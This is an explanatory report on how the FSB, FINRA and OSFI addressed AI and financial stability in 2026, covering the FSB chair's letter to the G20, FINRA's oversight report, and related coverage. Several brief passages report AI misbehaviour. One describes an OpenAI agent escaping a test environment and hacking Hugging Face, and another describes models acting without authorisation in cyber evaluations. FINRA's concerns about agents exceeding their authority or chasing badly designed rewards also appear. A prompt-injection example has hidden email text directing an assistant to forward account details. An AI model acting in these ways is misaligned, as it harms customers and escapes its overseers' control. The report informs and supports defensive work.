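# AI and financial stability: what FINRA, OSFI and the Financial Stability Board said in 2026

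## What did the press report in August 2026, and who are the three bodies?

On 31 August 2026 InvestmentNews, a US trade publication for financial advisers, reported that regulators had come to see artificial intelligence (AI) as "a structural threat to the stability of global financial markets" as well as a compliance problem for individual firms (Randall, 2026). *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* attributed the warning to three bodies. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of financial authorities internationally. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees brokers in the US, and the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) supervises banks, insurers and pension plans in Canada.

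A summary line under the headline said all three bodies were worried about "stretched valuations, rising retail leverage and cyber vulnerabilities". These are share prices that look high for what companies earn, borrowing by individual investors to enlarge their bets, and weaknesses in computer systems that attackers can exploit. Wealth Professional's *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* gave Canadian readers the same opening and summary line. The body of Randall's article only partly supports that line, because the first two worries come from the FSB alone.

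### The terms of the claim

Financial stability is the ability of the financial system as a whole to keep working through shocks. If a large bank fails on a Friday and shops across the country can still take card payments on Monday, the system has stayed stable.

Systemic risk is the risk that trouble spreads until it disrupts the whole financial system. For instance, a failing investment fund may sell its bonds in a hurry and push their price down, causing losses at banks that never dealt with the fund. Some harms from AI are not systemic. A chatbot that gives bad advice to one broker's clients may lose them a lot of money without disrupting the rest of the system.

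Leverage means using borrowed money or derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else) to hold a position larger than one's own capital. An investor who buys $200 of shares with $100 of their own money and $100 of borrowed money loses 20% of their own money if the shares fall by 10%.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as Claude Mythos Preview from the US company Anthropic. According to Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20*, OSFI has warned that this model can find weaknesses in software and generate ways to exploit them "at machine speed". Frontier models change quickly, so it matters when a document about AI was written.

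### Three documents and their dates

Randall's source for the FSB was a letter from its chair, Andrew Bailey, who is also Governor of the Bank of England. Bailey wrote to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20 group of major economies before their meetings in Asheville, North Carolina, on 31 August and 1 September. According to the FSB's (2026) summary, he warned of a disorderly fall in markets and of the effect of frontier AI on cyber risk. Randall also cited FINRA's 2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report for brokerage firms, and a joint report by OSFI and the Financial Consumer Agency of Canada (FCAC) on how financial institutions use AI and the resulting risks.

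| Document | Date | Concerns from the summary line that Randall's text draws from it |
|---|---|---|
| FSB chair's letter to the G20 | 28 August 2026 (published 31 August) | Valuations, retail leverage, cyber vulnerabilities |
| FINRA's 2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report | 9 December 2025 | None |
| OSFI-FCAC report on AI uses and risks | 24 September 2024 | Cyber vulnerabilities |

The summary line merges three documents of different dates and purposes. Randall used FINRA's report for points about poor data, biased models and the supervision of AI-written messages to clients, but not for its long coverage of cyber attacks and fraud. OSFI and FCAC provided figures on the spread of AI in Canadian finance, the rising cost of severe cyber attacks, the threat from cloned voices, and a global IT outage in July 2024 that caused an estimated $5.4 billion in losses. Randall used the outage to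 illustrate third-party concentration, the dependence of many institutions on the same few outside technology providers. Nothing in these passages concerns share prices or investors' borrowing.

The FSB published Bailey's letter three days after the date on it, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *FSB letter to G20 finance ministers on financial stability risks* (2026). Randall wrongly dated FINRA's report to January 2026. FINRA released it on 9 December 2025, according to Sidley's *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), and InvestmentNews itself covered the release that day in *FINRA flags GenAI, cyber fraud, and sales practices in 2026 regulatory agenda* (2025). FINRA (2025) explained in a bulletin on 10 December that it had published the report earlier than usual because firms wanted it for their annual planning. Randall's date is only weeks off, but it puts the report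 in the same year as Bailey's letter.

The age of the Canadian report matters more, and Randall gave no date for it. The government's catalogue record for the report from OSFI (2024) lists a date of 24 September 2024 and a modification on 16 October. The survey data come from a voluntary questionnaire that OSFI and FCAC sent out in December 2023. They reported that about half of institutions used AI in 2023 and that 70% expected to by 2026. Someone reading the article in August 2026 could easily mistake the 70% figure, a forecast more than two years old, for a current measurement.

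The three bodies also wrote for different readers. Bailey was telling ministers and central bankers about dangers to the financial system. FINRA was summarising its examiners' findings for compliance staff and describing practices that firms might copy. Its introduction says the report "does not create any new legal or regulatory requirements". Randall wrote that FINRA was "requiring" firms to supervise AI-enabled dealings with clients as strictly as any others. Those duties come from existing rules, and FINRA's *GenAI*, the report's section on generative AI (AI that produces text, code, images or other content), explains that those rules apply to any technology. OSFI and FCAC described the practices in their report as "not meant to serve as guidance". They did write of "emerging systemic risks" from AI, so Randall had some reason to include OSFI among the bodies that see a threat to financial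 stability. He had much less reason to include FINRA, at least based on the report he chose.

Randall did not cite OSFI's bulletin on frontier AI, which is far closer in date and subject to Bailey's letter than the 2024 report. OSFI published the bulletin in April 2026 and updated it on 13 July, as Wealth Professional reported alongside its account of the letter. OSFI had also co-hosted a workshop on AI and financial stability on 29 October 2025 with Canada's finance department, the Bank of Canada and the Global Risk Institute, which OSFI's *FIFAI II* describes. FINRA has published on AI since at least June 2020, when it released a report on the subject. CNN's coverage of the August news was narrower. Cooban's *Advanced AI threatens the world's financial system, watchdog says* was based on Bailey's letter and led with cyber attacks.

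### The Financial Stability Board

G20 leaders created the FSB in 2009, during the global financial crisis, and gave it a broader mandate than its predecessor, the Financial Stability Forum. The finance ministers and central bank governors of the Group of Seven had given the Forum its mandate in 1999. The first task listed in the *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012) is to "assess vulnerabilities affecting the global financial system", so warning about AI and market stability is part of the FSB's job.

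The Financial Stability Board's members are finance ministries, central banks and supervisors from 24 countries and jurisdictions, along with international bodies such as the International Monetary Fund and the committees that write international standards for banks, insurers and securities markets. FINRA is not a member, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US government agency that oversees it, is. OSFI is also a member and helps to form the Board's common positions, so Randall's three bodies are not wholly independent of one another.

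The FSB cannot compel anyone. Its charter creates no legal rights or obligations, and it describes its policies as "not legally binding". Its members commit to implementing agreed standards at home and accept reviews by their peers. This can be effective because the officials who take part often have the power to act in their own countries. But if Bailey wants governments to set terms for the release of frontier models, national authorities or legislatures have to do it.

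According to the FSB's *Organisational Structure and Governance*, its secretariat in Basel has 40 members, most of them on loan from member authorities. The Plenary, the assembly of members' representatives, makes all formal decisions by consensus. The chair is the FSB's principal spokesperson and can alert ministers to a danger, but has no authority to give orders to a bank, a broker or an AI company.

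### FINRA

FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, which in the US means a private body that makes and enforces rules for an industry under government oversight. It took its present form in 2007, when the National Association of Securities Dealers combined with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated the exchange's member firms. Congress authorises its work and the SEC supervises it. According to InvestmentNews' *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority*, FINRA supervises more than 3,200 broker-dealers, which are firms that trade securities for their clients, themselves, or both. FINRA also counts more than 624,000 individual brokers under its oversight.

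FINRA writes rules for these firms, examines them, registers the people who sell securities, and disciplines those who break FINRA rules or federal securities law. Rule 3110, for example, requires each member firm to have a reasonably designed system for supervising its business. The rule still applies when a firm uses an AI tool for part of that supervision.

Most of this is conduct supervision, the oversight of how firms treat customers and behave in markets. For example, an examiner may check whether a broker's advertisement misleads investors, regardless of whether a person or an AI model wrote it. FINRA also looks at firms' finances, and its 2026 report has sections on net capital (the financial cushion that brokers must keep) and liquidity (their ability to make payments when due). But FINRA defines its mission as protecting investors and safeguarding the integrity of markets, and describes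 its field as "one critical part of the securities industry". It has no authority over the companies that build AI models or the banks that lend to those companies.

### OSFI

OSFI is an independent agency of the Canadian government. Parliament created it through the *Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions Act* (1985), which came into force on 2 July 1987, according to Justice Canada's consolidated text. OSFI answers to Parliament through the Minister of Finance and is funded by fees from the institutions it regulates. It covers more than 400 institutions, including every bank in Canada and federal trust companies, loan companies and insurers, as well as 1,200 private pension plans.

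OSFI does prudential supervision, which is oversight meant to keep banks, insurers and similar institutions solvent and able to pay. For example, it protects a bank's depositors by checking that the bank has enough capital to absorb its losses if many borrowers default. Under the statutory aims listed by Justice Canada, OSFI is also meant to "monitor and evaluate system-wide or sectoral events" that may harm the financial condition of the institutions it supervises. A fall in AI share prices, or an attack on a cloud provider that many banks use, could be such an event. In either case, OSFI would look first at the effects on Canadian institutions, whereas the FSB starts with the global system.

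OSFI has the strongest tools of the three. It can require an institution to correct a problem without delay, and its *Guide to Administrative Monetary Penalties* describes its legal authority to impose fines for violations. For banks and trust and loan companies, it also publishes a guide to its stages of intervention with the Canada Deposit Insurance Corporation, the federal insurer of bank deposits. According to Wealth Professional's *OSFI sharpens escalation playbook for Canadian banks and wealth arms*, OSFI rates each institution from 1 to 8. Ratings of 1 to 4 count as normal, 5 brings a warning, and 6 and 7 mark problems that the joint guide calls material and serious. A rating of 8 is the last stage, "Take control".

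A separate agency, FCAC, handles most conduct supervision of Canada's banks and wrote the 2024 report with OSFI. Under FCAC's *Guidelines for Commissioner's Direction*, its commissioner may issue a direction to a bank that has broken a consumer provision or seems likely to break one. FCAC and OSFI meet every quarter on a committee with the finance department, the Bank of Canada and the deposit insurer. Their joint authorship helps explain why the 2024 report covers customers' privacy and consent as well as risks to the institutions.

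## What did the FSB chair's letter to the G20 say?

Andrew Bailey's letter of 28 August 2026 contains two separate warnings about AI. The first is that a fall in prices could become disorderly, because AI-related shares are expensive and investors are using more leverage. The second is that frontier AI models could help attackers break into the computer systems of banks, exchanges and their suppliers. Bailey presented both risks as arising in an economy already under strain.

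### The economic setting

The conflict in the Middle East had pushed up energy prices and, with them, inflation. Bailey judged that the financial system had withstood the shock so far, according to *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026), a summary of the letter on the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow. But borrowing had become more expensive, and prices in several markets had begun to swing again.

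Bailey saw weaknesses in the market for government debt, where governments were selling large amounts of bonds and borrowing for shorter periods, while some investors were using more leverage. A government that borrows for ten years at 3% pays 3% until the bond matures. If it borrows for one year, it must borrow again at whatever rate investors demand twelve months later, so a rise in interest rates raises its costs much sooner. Seers reported for Reuters that the US Treasury had intervened in August to cap yields on long-term bonds after they reached their highest levels in decades.

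He was also worried about private credit, which means loans to companies from investment funds and other non-bank lenders. These funds are closely linked to the rest of the financial system and disclose little about their loans. Some also have a liquidity mismatch. For example, a fund may let investors withdraw money every three months after lending that money out for five years. If many investors ask for their money at once, the fund may have to refuse them or sell its loans at a loss.

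Neither weakness depends on AI, but both matter to Bailey's warnings because he thought one large shock, or several together, could trigger many vulnerabilities at once. A fall in AI shares would do more damage if it came while governments were struggling to sell their bonds.

### AI share prices and borrowed money

Bailey described asset valuations as stretched, particularly for AI-related investments. Economists disagree about the size of the investment boom behind those prices. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, cited estimates that put AI-related spending at between 1.8% and 5% of US gross domestic product, depending on the method. He added that analysts had so far found limited evidence of productivity gains. High share prices may still prove justified if the profits arrive later, so stretched valuations are not enough to predict whether or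 when prices will fall.

The letter's newer market concern was leverage in stock markets. Bailey pointed to leveraged exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which aim to deliver a multiple of an asset's daily return. A fund that aims for twice the return of a stock index should lose about 6% on a day when the index loses 3%. He also pointed to momentum strategies, in which investors buy what has recently risen and sell what has recently fallen. When many investors follow the same strategy, they tend to sell at the same time.

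Wealth Professional linked the leveraged ETFs and momentum trading to retail investors, which supports the phrase "rising retail leverage" in the InvestmentNews summary line. But that phrase covers only part of Bailey's concern. Regulation Tomorrow's account also includes hedge funds (lightly regulated funds for wealthy and professional investors) among the leveraged buyers of shares.

Bailey saw borrowing, or leverage, as only part of the problem. Roland (2026), in *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability*, quoted him as saying that "leverage is interacting with high valuations and market concentration". Concentration here means that a few very large companies account for much of the market's value, so an investor in a fund that tracks a whole share index may depend heavily on a handful of technology companies.

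Bailey was especially concerned about cross-investment between AI companies and hyperscalers, the few companies that run very large cloud-computing businesses. Suppose a hyperscaler buys a stake in an AI developer, which then spends much of the money renting the hyperscaler's computers. If the developer fails, the hyperscaler loses sales and has to write down its stake. Investors who thought they had spread their money across two companies would take losses on both. He warned that such links could spread a shock across markets and national borders.

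Bailey thought borrowing could amplify a correction because it makes losses larger and can force investors to sell. He was describing a vulnerability and did not predict a crash. In its press release, the FSB similarly called markets "vulnerable to a potentially disorderly correction".

### Frontier AI and the "most immediate concern"

Bailey described frontier AI as a further complication. He wrote that the models were showing more sophisticated autonomy and problem-solving, as well as "threat capabilities", or abilities that someone could use to cause harm. He wrote that "the most immediate concern" for the financial system was the models' potential effect on cyber risk.

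Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* quoted Bailey's view that frontier AI may be able "materially to alter the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk". Bailey then connected this to third-party concentration. If many banks rely on the same provider, an attack on that provider could disrupt all of them and make customers doubt even the banks that the attackers had not reached, which could threaten financial stability.

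He also argued that countries could not deal with it alone, writing that "the risks associated with frontier AI will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*). Knab (2026), in *FSB chair*, reported that Bailey regarded the differences between countries' laws, cyber defences and ability to recover as a vulnerability in themselves. A bank in a well-defended country may still depend on a software supplier in a country with weaker defences.

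Some news coverage probably gave "most immediate concern" a wider meaning than Bailey intended. Investment Executive's *FSB warns of frontier AI threat* described cutting-edge models as the "most urgent threat" to the global financial system. Martin also presented cyber risk from frontier AI as the most immediate concern facing the system as a whole. Bailey's words allow that reading, but in the FSB's press release the phrase comes straight after a sentence introducing frontier models, which suggests he meant the most immediate of the dangers from frontier AI. "Immediate" also refers to timing rather than size, so he does not seem to have been ranking that danger above government debt or share prices.

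The market warning and the cyber warning are independent. AI shares could fall without any attack if companies earn less than investors hoped, and attackers could shut down a payment system even when share prices are reasonable. Governments would need different measures for each, since better software security does not reduce investors' debts.

### What Bailey asked of governments

Bailey wrote that many jurisdictions had no protocols for managing the development, release and deployment of advanced frontier models. He asked authorities to support "safe and responsible model release" globally, and called this a priority for economic growth as well as financial stability.

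Two events gave the request some urgency. Seers noted that the US administration had tightly controlled the rollout of Anthropic's Mythos model and at one point restricted it to US nationals. In July an OpenAI agent had escaped a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Martin added that cybersecurity evaluations at Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had also led models to act without authorisation against outsiders' systems.

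The Mythos restrictions help explain why Bailey might want governments to act together. If one country lets only its own nationals use a model that can find weaknesses in software, banks elsewhere may have to prepare for attacks without the best tool for finding their own flaws. But wide access could give attackers the same tool. With the phrase "safe and responsible", Bailey leaves governments to decide how to balance these risks.

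### What Bailey asked of firms

Bailey asked much more specific things of financial firms and their technology suppliers. Knab called this guidance unusually concrete for an FSB letter.

**Faster patching.** A patch is a correction to software, often one that closes a weakness. Bailey told firms and authorities to expect more vulnerabilities and less time to patch them. He also warned that faster patching could create problems if firms could not test changes and recover from mistakes safely. For example, an untested patch installed overnight could leave a bank's customers unable to make payments in the morning. The global IT outage of July 2024 began with a faulty update to security software rather than an attack.

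Firms should be able to recover from **"bare metal"**, which means restoring critical systems and data onto computers with nothing installed. This matters when attackers destroy the operating systems as well as the files. Martin compared the letter with a scenario in Britain's National Risk Register, the government's list of major dangers to the country, in which an attack on financial infrastructure overwrites the data on hard drives. Restoring the systems could take years, and people who no longer trusted their recorded account balances might rush to withdraw their money.

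Bailey stressed the need for resilience in critical technology providers and other services that many institutions share. He wanted firms and providers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies". Most firms would set themselves an easier test. A bank may plan to switch to a backup cloud service if its main provider fails, but the backup may not have enough capacity if a hundred other banks try to switch on the same day.

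Bailey also wrote that frontier AI offered "significant opportunities" to strengthen cyber defence. Martin reported that the FSB was examining how financial firms could safely use frontier models for this purpose.

### Objections to the letter

Martin pointed out that companies such as Microsoft were issuing more patches, but that nobody had yet observed widespread exploitation of the newly disclosed flaws, which might mean that defenders were keeping up. Bailey's case does not depend on large attacks having already happened, because he wrote only that frontier AI "may" change cyber risk. Banks also need time to build and test recovery systems, so they cannot sensibly wait for the first serious attack. The Hugging Face incident is evidence that a model can break into an outside company's systems, but weaker evidence that one could break into a well-defended bank.

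The request to governments is vague, which is a more serious weakness. The advice on patching and recovery is specific enough for a bank's technology chief to turn into a work plan, but the letter tells finance ministers that their countries should support safe release without saying whether this means compulsory testing, licences for developers or limits on who can use a model. The FSB's press release refers only to "appropriate steps". In many countries, the finance ministry also does not write the rules for AI developers.

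In the same press release, the FSB said it was looking at what it could do about these challenges "within its mandate and expertise." Its mandate is finance, so it can coordinate how banks and their supervisors respond when a powerful model appears, but it cannot decide whether the model is released.

### What was new in August

Bailey had written to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors once before in 2026. In April he named sovereign bond markets, asset valuations and private credit as areas to watch closely, according to the FSB's (2026) summary of that letter. He was already worried that the conflict in the Middle East could cause several vulnerabilities to materialise at once. In October 2025 he had told the G20 that share valuations might be at odds with the uncertain outlook and that markets were open to a disorderly adjustment (FSB, 2025).

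| Letter to the G20's finance ministers and governors | Main warnings about markets | AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Valuations at odds with an uncertain outlook | Introduced a report on monitoring the use of AI in finance |
| April 2026 | Sovereign bonds, valuations, private credit | Not one of the three areas to watch |
| August 2026 | The April concerns, plus leverage in equity markets | Cyber risk from frontier AI; call for safe model release |
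| October 2026 | Volatile sovereign bonds, private credit | AI risks; final sound practices for firms |

Seers reported that in the August letter Bailey repeated his warnings about AI valuations and government debt, and raised leverage in equity markets as an emerging concern.

Bailey's earlier letters had not covered frontier AI, but the FSB's Plenary had discussed it in London on 1 June. According to the FSB's (2026) account of the meeting, the Middle East conflict and the unveiling of powerful frontier models were new developments that had complicated the risks. Members thought that such models might sharply increase cyber risks and that rushed or badly executed patching might add to the problem. They also discussed leverage in government bond markets. Bailey's main additions in August were leverage in equity markets and how governments should handle the release of models, neither of which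 appears in the account of the June meeting.

In May, before Bailey's letter, the Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority had urged financial firms to improve their defences against AI-related cyber attacks, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A month later, the leaders of the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that frontier AI would transform both cyber attack and defence within months. In his letter, Bailey raised the same concern with finance ministers and central bankers.

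### The FSB's other work on AI

The FSB had been studying AI for years before the letter, mostly the effects of its use by financial institutions. In November 2024 it published a report on AI and financial stability that identified four main vulnerabilities: dependence on a few technology providers, trading that becomes more alike because firms use similar models, cyber attacks, and weaknesses in models and data. Bailey's August letter raises two of these again, cyber attacks and dependence on a few providers. The high price of AI companies' shares was not among the four.

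A second report, in October 2025, covered how authorities monitor the use of AI in finance. The FSB found that most authorities were at an early stage. They lacked shared definitions and comparable data, and they struggled to tell how critical an AI service was to the bank using it. This is an obstacle to the resilience Bailey later asked for, because a supervisor who does not know which banks rely on an AI provider cannot say how many would stop working if it failed. According to the FSB's (2025) summary, Bailey introduced the report in his October 2025 letter, which also said that the FSB would shift its focus from writing new policy to monitoring risks and helping members carry out agreed reforms.

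The next project was a set of sound practices for financial institutions that adopt AI, which the FSB developed at the request of the US presidency of the G20. The FSB published a draft for consultation on 10 June 2026. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026), the 12 practices apply to all types of financial institution. The first four cover governance across the organisation, including the role of the board and senior managers in deciding whether to adopt an AI technology and on what scale. The other eight cover the stages of developing and using an AI system.

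The practices are voluntary, and the FSB did not intend them as an international standard, but it strongly encouraged boards and senior managers to consult them. According to the law firm Orrick (2026), the FSB did not develop the practices to address the risks of frontier models, although it thought that some would help. A bank could therefore adopt all 12 and still be unable to rebuild its systems from bare metal.

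Skadden's *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) predicted that the FSB's voluntary practices would influence supervision because they bring together expectations already emerging among major regulators. The law firm advised institutions to compare their governance with the draft practices, keep a central inventory of their AI systems and strengthen their management of risks from outside suppliers. An inventory would also help with the problem the FSB found in 2025, since a bank cannot report its dependence on an AI provider without a record of where it uses that provider's models.

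The consultation closed on 22 July, and the FSB published the responses in August. Respondents included the American Bankers Association, the Association of German Banks, the American Property Casualty Insurance Association, the AI Standards Lab and at least one person writing independently (FSB, 2026). The Global Financial Markets Association welcomed the consultation and the FSB's leadership on the subject in its letter of 21 July (GFMA, 2026). The respondents were commenting on the June draft, not on Bailey's warnings of 28 August.

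### The G20's response in Asheville

The joint text from the meeting, the U.S. Treasury's *G20 Chair's Statement* (2026), mentions AI in five of its 17 paragraphs, mostly as a source of economic growth. The ministers and governors welcomed investment in AI and computing because it could raise productivity. They expected the economies that embrace AI responsibly to "set the pace of global growth in the years ahead".

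In the passage on investment, the ministers did accept that AI's risks need attention, among them possible risks to finance and other individual industries, and they backed the use of AI to strengthen cyber resilience. Another passage deals with fraudsters who exploit AI. The central banks undertook to distinguish carefully between gains in what an economy can produce and changes in demand. If companies spend heavily on data centres before AI has raised output, the spending may push up prices, and a central bank that mistook it for higher productivity could keep interest rates too low.

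The ministers looked forward to the final version of the FSB's sound practices and affirmed their commitment to dealing with vulnerabilities in finance. They did not take up Bailey's request on model release. Their statement contains no commitment on how countries should manage frontier models, and nothing about stretched share prices or investors' leverage.

This omission is not good evidence of a considered rejection, because Bailey dated his letter only three days before the meeting began, and officials usually negotiate such statements well in advance. The US presidency had also built its agenda around growth and lighter regulation. China objected to four paragraphs of the text, but that does not explain the omission, because none of them mentions AI. They cover the world economy and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, trade and financial imbalances, and the debts of poorer countries.

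### The October letter

Bailey wrote to the same group again before its meeting in Bangkok on 15 October. The FSB published the letter on 12 October, and *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026) reproduced the accompanying press release. In the press release, the FSB listed AI among the main risks to the global financial system, alongside volatile sovereign bond markets and private credit, but did not repeat the August call for safe model release or the warning about leverage in equity markets.

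The main addition on AI was the final version of the 12 sound practices, which the FSB had revised after the consultation. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) presented them as a framework for strengthening AI governance in financial institutions. They remained voluntary, and Hodge's *Financial Stability Board sets out 12 'sound practices'* (2026) described them in November as practices institutions "should consider".

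The FSB also said that the safe adoption of AI across the financial system would remain an important part of its agenda in 2027 because the technology was developing quickly. This commits it to further work on how banks and other institutions use AI. The August request also covered how developers release their models.

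## What has FINRA said about AI and about investors' borrowing?

FINRA has published a good deal about AI and about investors' borrowing, but it treats them separately. Its AI guidance covers how brokers use the technology and how criminals use it against brokers. Its rules and statistics on borrowing cover all shares, whether or not the companies are involved in AI. Bailey's market warning in August depended on considering the two subjects together.

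FINRA's main text on AI is its 2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report, the December 2025 document that Randall cited. The report has a standalone five-page section on generative AI. According to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), the section greatly expands on what FINRA wrote about the subject the year before.

### How brokers use generative AI

FINRA sorted brokers' uses of generative AI into 14 types, including translation, writing code and answering questions through chatbots. The most common is summarising long documents and extracting facts from them. For example, an employee might ask a model to find every fee in a 200-page fund prospectus. Firms had started with internal tasks like this one, mainly to save time. Because the work was internal, an employee could still catch a mistake before it reached a customer.

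FINRA named two main ways AI outputs can be wrong. A hallucination is false or misleading information that a model presents as fact. FINRA uses "bias" for any output that is skewed or incorrect because of the model's design or because its data are limited or inaccurate. That includes "concept drift", in which a model trained on old data relies on patterns that no longer hold. A model trained mostly on years of near-zero interest rates might treat a 5% bond yield as a sign that the borrower is in trouble, even though 5% has become ordinary.

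FINRA mentioned limited or outdated data while defining bias, in a list of points that firms "may want to consider". Randall wrote that FINRA "explicitly warns against reliance on limited or outdated datasets", which is a little strong.

The same list includes practical suggestions. Business and technology experts should both review a proposed use before the firm approves it. The firm should test the model for privacy, reliability and accuracy, and keep checking its answers once employees or customers are using it, because its performance may decline over time.

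FINRA's AI section contains no findings from examinations, whereas its section on money laundering lists specific failures at firms, such as automatically approving new accounts when the applicant's Social Security number belonged to a dead person. The AI section is therefore good evidence of what brokers were doing with generative AI in 2025 and of what worried FINRA, but much weaker evidence that AI had already harmed customers.

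### A chatbot and the existing rules

Because FINRA's rules are neutral about technology, a broker keeps its duties when it hands a task to software.

Suppose a customer asks the chatbot on a broker's website what a technology fund charges and how risky it is. The chatbot replies that the fund charges 0.2% a year and has never had an annual loss of more than 10%. But the fund raised its fee to 0.5% after the model's training data ended, and it lost 30% in 2022. The wrong fee comes from outdated data, and the invented record of small losses is a hallucination.

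FINRA's Rule 2210 requires a broker's communications with the public to be fair and balanced, and prohibits misleading claims. According to Covington's *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms’ Use of GenAI* (2025), a chatbot's replies may count as correspondence, retail communications or institutional communications, and each category has its own review and record-keeping requirements. A written message that reaches 25 or fewer retail investors within 30 days is correspondence, which a firm can usually review after sending it. A message that reaches more than 25 in that period is a retail communication, which a qualified supervisor must generally approve before use.

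Chatbot answers are hard to place in these categories. If the chatbot writes a new answer for each customer, each answer may be correspondence, but if it gives 500 customers the same answer about the fund, the firm may have issued a retail communication without approving it.

Rule 3110, the supervision rule, also requires the firm to have a reasonable system for catching such errors. The firm might compare the fees in the chatbot's answers with the funds' current prospectuses every night. Federal record-keeping rules require brokers to keep their business communications, which would include this exchange. FINRA suggested that firms also log prompts and answers and record which version of the model produced them. Without these records, the firm would struggle to find other customers who were told the wrong fee.

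More rules apply if the chatbot goes beyond facts. If it tells the customer to buy the fund, that may count as a recommendation, and the SEC's Regulation Best Interest requires brokers to act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend an investment. If it predicts that the fund will return 9% next year, it may break Rule 2210's restrictions on performance forecasts. FINRA's *Notices* include an amendment that will relax those restrictions by allowing certain projections and targeted returns from 1 February 2027. They also include a request for comments, which closed on 11 September 2026, on wider changes to the rule.

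Because FINRA's rules are technology-neutral, it could hold a firm responsible for its chatbot without first writing new ones. But firms must work out what "reasonably designed" supervision means for software that may give different answers to the same question. FINRA's suggestions help, but following them does not guarantee compliance.

### AI agents

Agentic AI plans and carries out tasks with limited human direction. FINRA treated it as an emerging trend and saw benefits, because agents can automate work across more data and systems than older software, possibly at lower cost. It also listed ways agents could harm "investors, firms or the markets".

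Several of these come from the agent's freedom to act. An agent may act without a person's approval or exceed the authority its user meant to give it. For example, a customer might ask an agent to keep at least $1,000 in cash in an account. The agent might then sell a fund the customer has held for 20 years, because that is the quickest way to raise the money, and leave the customer with a large tax bill. If the agent took 30 steps to reach that decision, the broker may find it hard to work out why it sold the fund.

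FINRA was also concerned that agents could misuse sensitive data or lack specialist knowledge of the industry. It warned that a badly designed reward can lead an agent to pursue the wrong goal, a risk familiar from AI research. For example, an agent rewarded for the number of orders it completes may trade more often than is good for customers.

Firms might respond by limiting which systems an AI agent can access, recording its actions, and requiring a person to approve some of its decisions. FINRA presented these measures as questions to consider. It did not set a minimum standard or say which decisions need approval, which is understandable because brokers had barely begun to use the technology.

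FINRA followed the report with a request for member firms' views on AI agents. In InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback*, Greg Ruppert, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, described systems that can plan, decide and act without traditional rules-based programming. The article linked FINRA's concern to firms' move from pilot projects to everyday use.

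FINRA's next annual report, for 2027, also covers AI agents. Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, reported on 7 December that FINRA wanted brokers to tighten their controls on AI, defences against fraud and handling of complex products. The article's subtitle describes deepfake scams, account takeovers and event contracts (bets on whether something will happen) as "compliance risks for broker-dealers". Bailey also worried about private credit, but his concern was its links with the rest of the financial system.

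In the 2026 report, FINRA mostly considered one agent at one firm. It did not discuss what might happen if agents at hundreds of firms reacted to the same news in the same way, although the FSB had named increasingly similar trading as a vulnerability in 2024.

### AI-enabled fraud and cyber attacks

FINRA's most concrete material on AI concerns criminals. Its 2026 report describes how fraudsters use generative AI to break into existing brokerage accounts or open new ones in other people's names:

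- They study a person's social media posts and write a personal email that leads the victim to a fraudulent website.
- They clone an investor's voice and persuade the broker to change who can access the account.
- They produce false driving licences and bank statements.
- They turn photographs from social media into deepfake selfies, which can defeat brokers' identity checks.

The last method shows how AI can weaken identity checks. A selfie used to give a broker fair evidence that the applicant was a real person who matched the identity document, but now the broker may need more. FINRA suggested extra checks when someone logs in from an unusual place or makes an unexpected transaction, and limits on withdrawals just after a change of password or contact details. If a thief gets into an account, for example, a two-day hold on withdrawals gives the real customer time to notice.

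Generative AI also helps attackers write malicious software. FINRA described polymorphic malware, which keeps changing its appearance so that security products do not recognise it. FINRA also warned that AI models could turn people without technical ability into "sophisticated cybercriminals".

The strength of FINRA's evidence on AI-enabled fraud varies. In the cybersecurity section, FINRA separated threats it had observed at firms, such as ransomware and stolen data, from emerging threats it knew of through partnerships, and put AI-enabled fraud in the second group. In the money laundering section, it wrote more firmly that fraudsters were "increasingly using GenAI tools" to get into accounts. FINRA did not estimate in either section how many frauds involved AI or how much money the victims lost, so the report does not show how far AI has made fraud worse.

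Account fraud can affect share prices as well as its direct victims. In a "pump and dump", criminals drive up the price of a little-traded share and then sell their own holding. According to FINRA, some now use hijacked accounts to buy the shares. The victims are left with nearly worthless shares they never chose, and other investors may have bought at the inflated price. But these schemes mostly involve small companies, and a false price for one is very unlikely to endanger a bank or a stock exchange.

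FINRA continued to publish on these subjects in 2026. Its *Guidance* includes a resource from 6 March that introduces generative AI and discusses prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material a model will read. For example, a customer's email might contain invisible text telling the broker's AI assistant to forward account details to a stranger. On 10 August, FINRA published 12 cybersecurity principles for its members, and on 6 October it released a podcast about deepfakes, cloned voices and invented identities. It also sent alerts about incidents such as a breach at Klue, a sales software supplier, that exposed customer data held on other companies' platforms.

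### How much investors have borrowed

Margin debt is money that investors borrow from brokers against the securities in their accounts. FINRA requires brokers to report their totals every month and publishes the industry total. According to FINRA's *Margin Statistics*, investors owed $1,417 billion at the end of July 2026, compared with $1,023 billion a year earlier. The total was $1,502 billion in June, which EconoTimes' *U.S. Margin Debt Growth Slows to 31.4% but Stays Near Record* (2026) describes as the peak.

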